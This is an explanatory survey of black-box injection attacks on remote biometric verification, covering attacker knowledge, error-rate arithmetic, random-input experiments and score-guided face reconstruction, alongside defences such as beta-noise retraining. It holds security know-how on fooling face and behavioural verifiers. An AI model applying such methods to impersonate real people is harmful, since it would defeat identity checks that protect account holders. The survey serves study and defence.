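# Black-box injection attacks on biometric verification: what the attacker must know and how realistic the threat is

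## Injection attacks, black-box access and error rates

Biometric verification automatically checks a claimed identity against a physical or behavioural trait, most often a face, voice or fingerprint. Banks and public services now do this remotely. The customer records their face with a phone, and a server compares it with a passport photograph or a picture from an earlier session. In an injection attack, the attacker exploits this remote setup by bypassing the camera and submitting a picture, video or recording of their choice as though the camera had just captured it.

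An outsider usually cannot inspect the model that makes the decision. Researchers call this black-box access. The attacker can submit inputs and see some output, but does not know the model's architecture or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. What the attacker can achieve depends on details the term doesn't cover, such as how many attempts they get and what the system returns after each one.

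### From the camera to the decision

When someone opens a bank account from home, the bank's app asks for a photograph of an identity document and then for a selfie or short video taken with the phone's camera. A liveness check tests whether the recording comes from a live person in front of that camera. It may require the customer to blink or turn their head, or it may only examine the image. Next, in feature extraction, a model turns the face into a template, a list of perhaps 512 numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. The system compares this template with a reference template, made from the document photograph or from a face enrolled earlier, and computes a similarity score. The verifier, which is the system that performs all these steps, accepts the customer if the score is above a set threshold.

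Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, write the last two steps as one inequality. In most modern face systems, the two templates, x and y, are vectors of length one. Their similarity is the inner product ⟨x, y⟩, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. The verifier accepts when ⟨x, y⟩ > τ, where τ is the threshold. Because this rule compares only templates, any file whose template lies within the angle set by τ of the victim's passes the comparison, even if it does not look much like the victim to a human.

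An injected sample enters between the camera and the feature extraction. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of an international standard for testing defences, starts from an older map of nine points where a biometric system could be attacked. In a Type 1 attack, also called a presentation attack, the attacker shows the real sensor (point 1) something fake, such as a mask, a printed photograph or a video on a second phone. In a Type 2 attack, which the draft calls an injection attack, the attacker replaces the captured sample with another one behind the sensor, "before the execution of the feature extraction process". The text may still change, since publication is planned for 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

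The distinction matters because liveness checks were developed as a defence against presentation attacks. The *Glossary* to the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, treats liveness detection as one kind of presentation attack detection. Kévin Carta, director of the testing laboratory CLR Labs, said in a talk that good liveness checks easily recognise a screen in front of the camera, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera (Biometric Update, *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*). An injected video has no glare or pixel grid from a screen, but the check can still catch it by other signs, such as a blur around the mouth of a synthetic face.

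Definitions of "injection" vary. NIST's covers any untrusted biometric information or media that an attacker supplies to a program, which includes a forged picture of a passport. In Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*, injection can happen anywhere between the sensor and the component that compares templates. Some verifiers take templates directly because the phone has already extracted the features. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) attacked such verifiers in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*. Their attacker acts after feature extraction, so the attack is, strictly speaking, outside Type 2. The paper also covers verifiers that take raw samples, where the ISO definition does apply.

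### Three separate problems for the attacker

ISO/IEC list five conditions for a successful injection at verification. The attacker's sample must replace the genuine one, the system must be able to process it, the comparison must end in a match, the surrounding security procedures must not prevent the attack, and any injection detector must fail to flag the sample. The attacker therefore has three problems to solve: getting into the data flow, passing the liveness check, and matching the victim.

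An attacker can inject data by substituting something that the verifier takes for a real camera, or by letting a real camera record and swapping the data on its way to the other components. Both methods require partial control over the device, which in a remote check is normally the attacker's own and unsupervised. Carta considers intercepting the data generally harder than using a false camera, and ISO/IEC consider phones harder to subvert than computers. Knowing the face model's weights would not help with any of these steps. Defences at this point can also work without analysing the face. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes a detector that uses no visual cues from the video and complements the liveness check.

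The other two problems involve the models, and solving one may not solve the other. A stolen photograph of the victim will probably match but cannot show the head turning on request, while a live video of the attacker can show this but has the wrong face. This is why ISO/IEC single out face swapping, which puts the victim's face on the attacker's movements, as well suited to checks that ask for an action. In the draft, the injection instrument is whatever the attacker injects, and the injection method is how the attacker gets it into the system. An instrument can be an unaltered recording, an altered one or a wholly artificial sample, and it also has to pass any check on image quality.

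Many experiments test only the matching step. Paik and Hwang, for example, submitted digital faces to face-matching models and left tests against whole systems for later work. This is a reasonable way to study a matcher, but an attack that matches nine victims in ten still fails if it never passes the liveness check. The matching rate is therefore an upper limit on the attacker's success rate against the full system with the same samples.

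### What "black-box" leaves open

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model and in what they see when they submit a sample. The attackers below are listed from most knowledge to least.

| What the attacker has | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | Calculating on their own computer how any change to a picture would change the result |
| Templates | Learning to turn templates back into faces, then applying this to a stolen template of the victim |
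| Similarity scores | Seeing whether one submission came closer to the victim than another |
| Accept-or-reject answers | Learning only whether a submission crossed the threshold |
| No answers before the real attempt | Preparing on some other model and hoping that the result carries over |

Only the top row is white-box access. Papers call every other row "black-box", so readers learn very little from that label about what the attacker needed. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier attacks on face recognition and applies the label both to those with template feedback and to those with score feedback. The attacks in its comparison use between 100 and 300,000 submissions. Paik and Hwang's attacker also knows nothing about the target's internals, but gets only accept-or-reject answers, and at most 30 of them.

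Other fields that study attacks on machine learning have the same problem. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks, mainly on image classifiers, and sorted them by whether the attacker can query the target beforehand, how detailed the answers are, and the amount and quality of the attacker's relevant data. They found that some papers claimed to beat an older method after giving it fewer resources than their own. In one case, Suya and colleagues gave the older method surrogate models, and the claimed improvement disappeared. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, points out that even "zero-knowledge" attackers receive labels or confidence scores and know something about the data behind the model.

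"Score feedback" can mean two different things. Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker submits faces to the target and gets back each one's similarity to the victim's enrolled face, so every score is direct evidence about the victim's template. In Paik and Hwang's set-up, the target returns only "accept" or "reject", and the attacker gets scores by buying access to the commercial service behind the target and comparing pairs of their own pictures. Those scores reveal how the model arranges faces in general but contain no information about the victim.

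Besides the kind of feedback, at least four other things stay open when a paper says "black-box".

The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker may submit. Paik and Hwang allow 5, 10 or 30 attempts, which they consider typical of deployed systems. A system may reset the count after some time or after a successful login. Queries to a service the attacker pays for do not count against this limit, so a paper can report a tiny budget on the target and a very large one elsewhere.

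Some attacks use a surrogate, a model that the attacker owns or rents and uses in place of the unknown target. Kim and colleagues rely on one. Well-trained face models tend to place faces at similar distances from one another, so what the attacker learns from the surrogate roughly holds for the target, and more closely the more alike the two models are. Zhao and colleagues' attacker needs no surrogate and may not even know whether the system uses faces or voices. When submitting templates, this attacker needs to know their length, a plausible range for each number, and the victim's username.

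A photograph of the victim helps the attacker more than anything else on this list. Kim and colleagues and Paik and Hwang both assume that the attacker has no prior information about the enrolled person, and much of their methods is designed to make up for that. ISO/IEC calls a digital copy of the victim's trait the most straightforward route to a match, and classes two-dimensional faces as easy to collect from the web and social networks. An attacker with a good photograph may not need scores or a surrogate to get a match, and can concentrate on the liveness check.

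Finally, the attacker may know who supplied the face-matching model. Access is still black-box, because this reveals no weights, but the surrogate can then be the same model that the target uses rather than an approximation of it. Paik and Hwang note that transparency rules sometimes require a company to disclose its supplier, and that suppliers publish the names of customers. Whether attackers outside the laboratory have any of these advantages is disputed.

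### Error rates and the impostor who makes no effort

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the verifier wrongly accepts. Zhao and colleagues call it the false positive rate and treat "false acceptance rate" as a synonym. Paik and Hwang reserve "false acceptance rate" for errors of the whole system and "false match rate" for errors of the matcher. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but makes the verifier reject more genuine users. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection are equal.

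Suppose a test compares 10,000 mismatched pairs of pictures, each showing two different people, and 1,000 genuine pairs, each showing the same person. At a threshold of 0.3, the verifier accepts 200 of the mismatched pairs and rejects 20 of the genuine ones. Both error rates are 2 per cent, so that is the equal error rate. The operator finds this too lax and raises the threshold to 0.5. The verifier now accepts one mismatched pair, a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and rejects 60 genuine pairs, or 6 per cent. The equal error rate is still 2 per cent, because it is measured at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, which the operator no longer uses.

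Suppose an attacker targets 50 customers of this verifier, with up to ten tries on each, and stops on a customer as soon as one try works. The attacker gets in as 20 of them, in five tries on average, and uses all ten tries on each of the other 30. In total, 20 of 400 tries succeed. The attack success rate is 5 per cent counted by attempts and 40 per cent counted by people. Paik and Hwang count people, and an attack on a person succeeds if any one of the attacker's pictures matches.

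An attack's success rate also depends on the match threshold. Kim and colleagues observe that earlier attack research mostly used thresholds with a false match rate of about 1 in 1,000, while NIST's benchmark for one-to-one face comparison reports results at 1 in a million. An attack that works very well at the first threshold can fail almost completely at the second.

To see what an attack adds, one needs to know how often somebody would get in without any skill. This is the zero-effort impostor, who submits an ordinary picture of some other person and hopes for a false match. With one try, the chance of success is simply the false match rate. With several it grows, and the sum is easy. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a single try fails with probability 0.99999. If the tries are independent, thirty of them all fail with probability 0.99999³⁰, or about 0.9997. The chance that at least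 one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.99999³⁰ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03 per cent, about one victim in 3,300. For rates this small, multiplying the number of tries by the false match rate gives practically the same answer. The tries must be different pictures, of course. Sending the same photograph thirty times to a verifier that always gives it the same score amounts to one try.

Paik and Hwang both calculated and measured this baseline. At a nominal false match rate of 1 in 100,000, thirty randomly chosen faces matched between 0.041 and 0.062 per cent of the targeted people, depending on the collection of target photographs and on whether the verifier was an open-source model or Amazon's commercial service. At the nominal rate, thirty tries could match at most 0.03 per cent, even if the tries were not independent, because the chance that at least one succeeds is never greater than the sum of the separate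 chances. The true rate per try on these faces must therefore have been higher than the nominal one, roughly 1.4 to 2.1 in 100,000. Paik and Hwang state that the calculated figure holds only if the benchmark faces are representative of the population. The counts are also small, since one of the two target collections has 10,572 faces, and 0.062 per cent of that is six or seven people. An attack that only doubles the calculated baseline at such a strict threshold therefore shows little, and the measured baseline is the better comparison.

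The same arithmetic shows that an attacker learns little from a rejection. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. When "reject" is 99.999 per cent certain in advance, the answer carries on average less than two ten-thousandths of a bit. Thirty such answers do not help a random guesser improve the next guess, whereas thirty similarity scores would each narrow down where the victim's template lies.

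The 0.03 per cent figure is for one chosen victim. An attacker who does not care whose account opens can try many accounts. With thirty tries on each of 10,000 accounts, again assuming independence, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The attacker would still have to get every sample into the data flow and past the liveness check, and the operator would have to overlook about 300,000 failed attempts.

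All of these baselines use ordinary samples from real people. Zhao and colleagues point out that using the false match rate to predict an attacker's chances assumes that the attacker submits samples through the same camera or touchscreen as other users. An attacker who can inject data can also submit inputs that no face or voice would produce, and the false match rate was never measured on those inputs.

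## Experiments with random inputs

Zhao and colleagues measured how often verifiers accept random inputs. Their attacker draws every number in a template at random from the permitted range, submits the template under the victim's username and gets back "accept" or "reject". After a rejection, the attacker draws new numbers.

The face systems described so far compare two templates, but the verifiers in this experiment use a separate classifier for each user. The operator trains it with that user's templates as positive examples and other people's templates as negative ones. The classifier then sorts every possible template into "this user" or "somebody else". Researchers often use this design for behavioural biometrics, which recognise people by how they walk or swipe.

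### The acceptance region

The acceptance region is the set of all templates that the classifier accepts for a given user. Zhao and colleagues rescale each of the n features to run from 0 to 1, so that the possible templates fill an n-dimensional cube with sides of length one. If f is the classifier and +1 stands for "accept", the acceptance region is

A = {x ∈ [0,1]ⁿ : f(x) = +1}.

A uniform random input is equally likely to land anywhere in the cube, so its chance of landing in the acceptance region A is the volume of A divided by the volume of the cube. Since the cube has volume 1, the attacker's chance of success on each try is the volume of A.

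The share of possible inputs that a verifier accepts can be large even when its measured error rates are zero. Suppose a verifier uses a single feature, such as swipe speed. All of the user's swipes lie between 0 and 0.5, everybody else's lie between 0.5 and 1, and the classifier puts its boundary at 0.5. In the test, it never rejects the user or accepts anyone else, so both error rates are zero. A number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 still passes half the time.

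Adding features does not necessarily make random inputs less likely to be accepted. If the classifier uses only the first of 512 features, the acceptance region still fills half the cube. But the region that the user's own samples occupy shrinks very fast as features are added. If the samples span half the range of every feature, they take up 2⁻⁵¹² (about 10⁻¹⁵⁴) of the cube. For real face templates, Zhao and colleagues put the average volume of this region at about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸. A random vector will practically never land there, so an accepted one almost always comes from a part of the cube with no training examples.

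### Sixteen rebuilt verifiers

To see whether this happens with real data, Zhao and colleagues rebuilt verifiers for four traits. The gait data came from 30 people wearing a phone at the waist, with 562 features per sample. The touch data came from 35 people who used a borrowed phone over a long period, with 27 features per swipe. The face data came from 100 people with several hundred pictures each, and a public model, FaceNet, turned each picture into 512 numbers. The voice data came from 118 speakers and was processed by a model that produces 1,024 numbers.

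They tested each trait with four kinds of classifier. A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates the two classes with a flat boundary, and a radial SVM allows a curved one. A random forest combines the outputs of 100 decision trees, and the fourth classifier was a neural network. They trained one model per user on 70 per cent of the data, with as many negative examples as positive ones, and used the rest to find the equal error rate. Then they submitted one million random vectors to each model and counted the acceptances, averaging over 50 repetitions.

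The table gives the results in per cent, averaged over users. The last two columns are for the same verifiers after a change to their training, explained below.

| Trait and classifier | Equal error rate | Random vectors accepted | Equal error rate, retrained | Random vectors accepted, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait, linear SVM | 16 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Gait, radial SVM | 14 | 18 | 14 | 4 |
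| Gait, random forest | 9 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Gait, neural network | 21.5 | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| Touch, linear SVM | 32.5 | 49 | 34 | 1 |
| Touch, radial SVM | 26.5 | 41 | 26.5 | 3 |
| Touch, random forest | 21 | 23 | 21 | 0 |
| Touch, neural network | 32.5 | 30 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Face, linear SVM | 5 | 15 | 6.5 | 11 |
| Face, radial SVM | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Face, random forest | 3 | 78 | 3 | 0 |
| Face, neural network | 9.5 | 10 | 6.5 | 4 |
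| Voice, linear SVM | 3 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Voice, radial SVM | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Voice, random forest | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Voice, neural network | 11.5 | 8 | 9 | 2 |

Before retraining, the acceptance rate for random vectors is above the equal error rate in 9 of the 16 configurations, though the gap is only half a percentage point for faces with a neural network. The gap is largest for faces with a random forest. Against a user whose acceptance region has the average volume of 0.78, the attacker needs 1/0.78, or about 1.3, tries on average, compared with the 33 or so expected from the equal error rate of 0.03.

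A verifier can be unsafe even if it accepts random vectors at a rate below its equal error rate. For voices, the neural network accepts 8 per cent of random vectors, compared with 11.5 per cent of ordinary impostors. But each random vector is an independent draw, so if the acceptance region is 0.08, the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of thirty is 1 − 0.92³⁰, or about 92 per cent.

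Acceptance rates also vary widely between users. With a random forest, the voice verifiers accepted 1 per cent of random vectors on average, but one of the 118 speakers had an acceptance region that filled nearly the whole cube, and two others had regions that filled about 50 and 30 per cent of it. For some people in the gait data, the verifier accepted nearly every random vector at a false match rate of around 20 per cent. An operator who checks only the system-wide figures would miss these accounts.

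These equal error rates, from 2 to 32.5 per cent, are far above the false match rates at which commercial face systems operate. A stricter threshold largely solves the problem for random forests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the trees classify empty parts of the cube differently, so a random vector gets only some of the votes and fails at a higher threshold. With the other classifiers, raising the threshold often barely changes the acceptance rate for random vectors. Three of the four gait classifiers still accepted a significant share of random vectors at thresholds where they rejected almost every genuine sample.

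### Random pictures and random swipes

An attacker who can only submit raw samples has less freedom, because the verifier's feature extraction turns the picture or swipe into a template. Zhao and colleagues tested random raw inputs separately for touch and faces, using 100,000 for each. For touch, they generated random finger paths within the limits of the screen. The verifiers accepted between 18 and 45 per cent of these, rates similar to those for random vectors.

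The face experiments included pictures in which every pixel had a random colour. The linear SVM accepted 12 per cent of these, compared with an equal error rate of 5 per cent. The radial SVM accepted 9 per cent of the random pictures but only 1 per cent of the random vectors, while the random forest accepted 2 per cent of the pictures and 78 per cent of the vectors. A verifier's resistance to one kind of random input is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to the other.

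This happens because FaceNet maps pictures of noise to a tiny part of the cube. The templates of all 100,000 pictures fit into a volume of about 5 × 10⁻³⁹⁰, equivalent to each of the 512 features staying within about 17 per cent of its range. The results therefore depend on which side of the boundary that part falls. This probably also makes the tries far from independent. An average of 12 per cent could come from a verifier that accepts nearly all noise for a few users and nearly none for the others. Trying again on the same account would then help the attacker little.

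Zhao and colleagues also skipped face detection and alignment, because the pictures contained no faces. A working product that runs a face detector first would probably reject them at that step.

### Why verifiers accept empty space, and a remedy

Training penalizes a classifier for putting examples on the wrong side of the boundary, but not for how it classifies regions without examples, so those regions can end up on either side. When one of the face features was divided into 100 equal intervals, 24 contained no samples from the user or anyone else. With hundreds of features, nearly all of the cube is empty.

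The acceptance region is larger when a user's own samples vary a lot. It is also larger when the negative examples vary little, because the classifier can then separate them from the user without a tight boundary. Zhao and colleagues tested both effects on artificial data with 50 users and 50 features. As they increased the spread of one user's samples, the acceptance region grew to almost the entire cube, while that user's error rates rose slightly and the system-wide averages did not change. Raising the number of users from 25 to 150 reduced the acceptance region only a little, so enrolling more people is a weak defence.

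To fix this, they fill some of the empty space with negative examples. For each user, they generate as many noise vectors as there are genuine samples, label them "somebody else" and retrain the classifier. They draw the noise from a beta distribution whose values fall mostly near 0 and 1, skewed away from the user's average on each feature. If a user's values for a feature centre on 0.2, the noise falls more often near 1 than near 0. Over many features, a noise vector will hardly ever resemble the user, so the classifier can learn to reject the noise without rejecting more genuine samples.

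This worked well in most configurations, as the last two columns of the table show. For faces with a random forest, acceptance of random vectors fell from 78 per cent to zero with no change in the equal error rate. The equal error rate rose in only 3 of the 16 configurations, with the largest increase, from 32.5 to 37.5 per cent, for touch with a neural network.

Zhao and colleagues write in their introduction that the remedy brings acceptance of random vectors below the false match rate in 15 of 16 configurations, and later that it does so in all 16. In their results, it does so in only 14. The two exceptions both use the linear SVM, where the retrained verifiers still accept 11 per cent of random vectors for faces, against a false match rate of 6.5 per cent, and 6 per cent for voices, against a false match rate of 3 per cent. The remedy also failed to protect two of the exposed speakers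 in the random-forest voice system.

Beta noise gave almost no protection against random pictures. The linear SVM's acceptance rate for them rose from 12 to 14 per cent. The noise vectors almost never land in the tiny region that random pictures occupy, so the classifier learns nothing about it. When Zhao and colleagues added templates of random pictures and swipes to the negative examples, acceptance fell to 3 per cent or less for every classifier. The operator therefore has to anticipate the kind of input an attacker will use.

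### What carries over to face verification

These were reconstructions built from public data, not working products. The attacker could use a program to submit inputs, and there was no liveness check. The paper assumes the attacker has already got past such defences.

Another reason for caution with faces is that Zhao and colleagues' classifiers learned from hundreds of pictures per person, while a bank that checks a selfie against a passport has one reference picture. Most modern face systems also use a cosine comparison, which accepts only templates close to the reference, so the acceptance region cannot spread into empty space. Zhao and colleagues tried a cosine comparison on artificial data and found an acceptance rate near zero for random vectors, but a higher equal error rate than with the trained classifiers.

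A random input can have an extremely small chance of passing. If the reference template is a unit vector of 512 numbers and the attacker submits a uniformly random direction, the cosine between the two is close to normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. A threshold of 0.3 is almost seven standard deviations above 0, and the probability of exceeding it is about 2 in a trillion. At a false match rate of 1 in a million, a photograph of a random stranger is about 500,000 times more likely to pass than the random direction.

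Against such a verifier, the attacker should therefore guess realistic faces rather than random numbers. Durbet and Lafourcade (2024), in *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security*, analyse systems that compare templates by similarity and answer only "accept" or "reject". They use the false match rate as the chance that a guess succeeds, and expect guesses that follow the distribution of real biometric data to do much better than uniform ones. *Scalable Secure Biometric Authentication without Auxiliary Identifiers* (2026) assumes the same threat, an attacker who bypasses the scanner and submits likely biometric values until one matches. Some attackers improve on ordinary faces with "master faces", which they optimise to match many people.

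### Guesses guided by yes-or-no answers

Garcia, Choi and colleagues (2018) tested both random and more realistic inputs two years before Zhao and colleagues, in *Explainable Black-Box Attacks Against Model-based Authentication*. They attacked face verifiers that returned only their decision. Their attacker is a registered user who knows the usernames of 15 of the 50 people enrolled but has no pictures of them.

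Garcia and colleagues compared three approaches. In the simplest, the attacker submits pictures of random pixels. In the second, the attacker distorts pictures of their own face, by changing pixels or by using a generative model to produce a natural-looking new face, and observes when the system stops recognising them. In the third, the attacker also trains a surrogate on the system's yes-or-no answers. An explanation method estimates which features of an input pushed a model towards its decision, and the attacker uses it to choose which features to change before trying another person's account.

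Garcia and colleagues' success rate is the share of attackers who passed as at least one other person. Against FaceNet with an SVM, 87 to 93 per cent of attackers using random pixels got in, after 20 to 30 queries on average. But they all got in as the same victim, so the high success rate does not show how many people could be impersonated. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that noise pictures cluster in one corner of the cube. The classifiers in Garcia and colleagues' experiments had to assign each picture to one of the enrolled people, so they assigned all the noise to whoever was nearest.

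Distorting the attacker's own face spread the successful attacks over more victims. The explanations helped most when the attacker worked with pixels, raising the success rate from 40 to 80 per cent against the SVM and from 60 to 87 per cent against a neural network. The explanations made little difference with generated faces, because 87 per cent of attackers already succeeded without them against each of the three classifiers.

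These attacks usually took 100 to 150 queries, well above the 5 to 30 attempts that Paik and Hwang consider typical of deployed systems. But many of these queries involve the attacker's own account, so a limit on failed attempts per victim would restrict only some of them.

As a defence, Garcia and colleagues added a class of random pictures, labelled "other", to the training data. This stopped the random-pixel attack but had little effect on generated faces. When they also trained the system on generated fakes, the success rate of explanation-guided generated faces fell from 87 to 20 per cent against the SVM but stayed at 93 per cent against the random forest.

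Garcia and colleagues concede that this part may not be fully black-box, because the generative model came from the same FaceNet project as the target. They therefore repeated the test on Face++, a commercial face recognition service. Random pixels never succeeded there. Generated faces worked for 53 per cent of attackers without explanations and 60 per cent with them. The percentages suggest that there were 15 attackers, in which case the difference is a single attacker. Garcia and colleagues counted a query as a success when the service ranked the claimed person first among the 50 enrolled, which is easier to achieve than a similarity above a strict threshold. The attacker also can't choose whose account the attack opens.

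### Later work on gait and touch

The replications of the random-input attack concern behavioural biometrics. In *iCTGAN*, Mo and Kumar (2022) repeated the attack on three sets of gait data with the same four kinds of classifier. On the data that Zhao and colleagues had used, the verifiers accepted an average of 12 per cent of random vectors, compared with about 16 per cent in the original study. The averages were lower on the two new sets, at 4.75 per cent for 55 people with a phone in the pocket and 7.75 per cent for 40 people with a smartwatch, and some classifiers there accepted no random vectors.

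Beta noise reduced the three averages to 1, 0.25 and 3.75 per cent. Mo and Kumar reduced them further, to 0.75, 0 and 2.5 per cent, by training a generative model on the other people's samples and using its output as extra negative examples. The overall error rates stayed about the same, except for a neural network on the smartwatch data.

*GANTouch* (Agrawal, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022) built touch verifiers for 117 people and submitted 10,000 random vectors to each model. The false match rate for ordinary impostors was 7 to 12 per cent, depending on the classifier, and the verifiers accepted 9 to 27 per cent of the random vectors. They accepted 24 to 34 per cent of vectors built from the average and spread of each feature in other public datasets. Building these vectors requires some data about how people in general swipe, but none about the victim.

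Agrawal and colleagues also found that ordinary swipes from people in other datasets were accepted more often than swipes from other people in the same dataset. In the usual test, the impostors are people whose other samples were used to train the classifier as negative examples. A false match rate measured that way can be too low even for an attacker who physically swipes the screen.

Zhao and colleagues left open in their conference slides whether the attack works on one-class systems, which learn only from the genuine user's data. *Relative Attention-based One-Class Adversarial Autoencoder for Continuous Authentication of Smartphone Users* (2022) reports a false acceptance rate of 0.01 per cent under "random attack", but there the term means a zero-effort impostor, another person using the phone as they normally would, so the result does not answer the question.

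More recent work focuses more on imitation than on random numbers. In *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication* (2023), nine people walked in 178 different ways to build a set of patterns to try against other people's verifiers. *Improving behavior based authentication against adversarial attack using XAI* (2024) uses explanation methods to defend systems that recognise users by their mouse movements, basing the decision on the movements that are hardest to mimic. The threat model of *BioMoTouch* (2026), a touch system, includes an attacker who studies secretly filmed videos of the victim and one who uses the finger of a sleeping victim. *LABBA* (2026), however, lists the injection of AI-generated data into the system among the attacks on behavioural biometrics.

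## Experiments with similarity scores

Some face recognition services return a similarity score with the decision or instead of it. An attacker who sees the score can estimate where the victim's template lies.

Templates of length one lie on the surface of a sphere. A rejection rules out only a small cap around the submitted face, while a score of 0.2 places the victim's template on a ring about 78 degrees from it. In three dimensions, the ring around a second face crosses the first ring in at most two places, and the score for a third face is usually enough to tell which is correct. Face templates have about 512 dimensions, so locating one exactly would take about 512 scores. The attacker can stop much earlier, because any template within the threshold angle of the victim's passes.

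The thresholds that Kim and colleagues estimated in *Breaking High Confidence* imply that similarity scores between different people vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.08. With that spread, a score reported to two decimal places carries about five bits of information, compared with a tiny fraction of a bit for a rejection.

### Hill-climbing

The oldest way to use scores is hill-climbing, which researchers described for biometrics as early as 1999. The attacker submits a face, changes it slightly, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats.

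Adler (2003), in *Sample Images can be Independently Restored from Face Recognition Templates*, used match scores alone to recreate a face from a template, which vendors at the time maintained nobody could do. His program altered the picture by adding or subtracting eigenfaces, patterns that capture the main ways faces in a collection differ. This keeps the picture face-like, whereas most random changes to pixels would not. With six variants per step, the score rose from 0.72, which on that system's scale meant two very dissimilar people, to 0.94, a very probable match. It levelled off after about 2,500 steps, or some 15,000 comparisons.

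Encrypting the stored template does not prevent this attack, because the attacker never reads the template. Adler contrasts the score with a password check, where an attacker who guesses wrong does not learn how close the guess was.

The BioAPI consortium, which wrote a programming standard for biometric software, recommended that systems return only rounded scores. A small change to the picture then usually does not change the score. Adler (2004), in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, got around this by spoiling one part of the picture until the score was just below a rounding step, so that a small improvement elsewhere would raise the rounded score. Each run took 135,000 comparisons. With the coarsest rounding, confidence that the rebuilt faces showed the target reached 97.8 per cent, compared with 99.8 per cent without rounding. According to Adler, the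 weaker result would not pass a system with a false acceptance rate of 1 per cent. Rounding therefore hindered the attack, at least at the coarsest level, though it also makes the score less useful to honest customers. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020) also found that rounding did not stop a search that evolves faces over many generations.

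The advantage of hill-climbing over guessing depends on the threshold. Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues (2009), in *Hill-Climbing Attack to an Eigenface-Based Face Verification System*, attacked 200 accounts by submitting templates rather than pictures. Their attacker draws templates from a statistical model of the population, sees which score best, shifts the model towards those and draws again. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1 per cent, this took 840 comparisons on average, hardly better than the 1,000 needed for guessing. At 0.01 per cent, it took about 4,500 comparisons instead of 10,000 and opened 86 per cent of the accounts. The other 28 accounts belonged to people whose own later pictures the system also rejected, and at this setting it rejected half of all genuine attempts.

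### From 300,000 submissions to 100

When face recognition moved from eigenfaces to neural networks, attackers had to search a much more complicated space. Some studies made the search easier by giving the attacker templates. Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, trained a network to turn templates back into faces. Training it takes a very large number of faces and their templates, but afterwards reconstructing a face from a stolen template takes only one pass through the network.

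*Black-Box Face Recovery from Identity Features* (Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that requires no training. The attacker has the victim's template and sees the template of every picture submitted. The attacker starts with a blurred shape, adds soft spots of light and dark, and keeps whichever spots bring the picture's template closer to the victim's. After 300,000 submissions, the mean similarity to the victim was 0.90.

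That number is weak evidence that the picture shows the right person, since the search maximised it directly. Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore compared the same pictures using FaceNet, a model not used in the attack, and the mean similarity was only 0.45. An attacker who only wants to pass the first model can ignore the FaceNet score, but it is the more important of the two for somebody who wants to know what the victim looks like or to get into a different system.

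A year later, in *Darker than Black-Box*, Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues (2021) returned to eigenfaces and used only similarity scores, so the attacker no longer needed templates. With 50,000 submissions, they reached a mean similarity of 0.97 to 0.98 on the attacked model and 0.62 to 0.63 on FaceNet. Some searches got stuck on the wrong person, so the program began with ten short runs and continued the most promising one.

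In *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) estimate the best direction of change by comparing two pictures altered in opposite ways. This paper and others report 20,000 queries for the attack, but this paper also describes 20,000 steps with two queries each, which makes 40,000. More steps kept raising the similarity on the attacked model, but the similarity on FaceNet levelled off after 20,000 to 25,000 steps and sometimes fell, because the search had begun to fit the peculiarities of the attacked model instead of the victim's face.

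In *Towards Query Efficient and Generalizable Black-Box Face Reconstruction Attack*, Park, Park and colleagues (2023) had already reconstructed faces with 4,000 queries. They used half to find a good starting face and half to refine it.

The step to 100 came in three papers from a group around Jae Hong Seo at Hanyang University in Seoul. *Scores Tell Everything about Bob* (Kim, Tan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on three commercial services and five open models. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) used it to make faces with a chosen appearance. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim and colleagues, August 2026) made it work at strict thresholds.

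| Study | Feedback | Submissions per victim | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razzhigaev and colleagues, 2020 | Templates | 300,000 | Mean similarity 0.90 |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues, 2021 | Scores | 50,000 | Mean similarity 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues, 2025 | Scores | 20,000 or 40,000 | Mean similarity 0.97 |
| Park and colleagues, 2023 | Scores | 4,000 | 96.25 per cent of victims at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 |
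| Kim and colleagues, 2024 | Scores | 100 | Over 20 per cent on Amazon's service, over 96 per cent on an open model |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Scores | 100 | Over 93 per cent on Amazon's service at its default threshold |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | Scores | 100 | 92.8 per cent on Amazon's service at threshold 99 |

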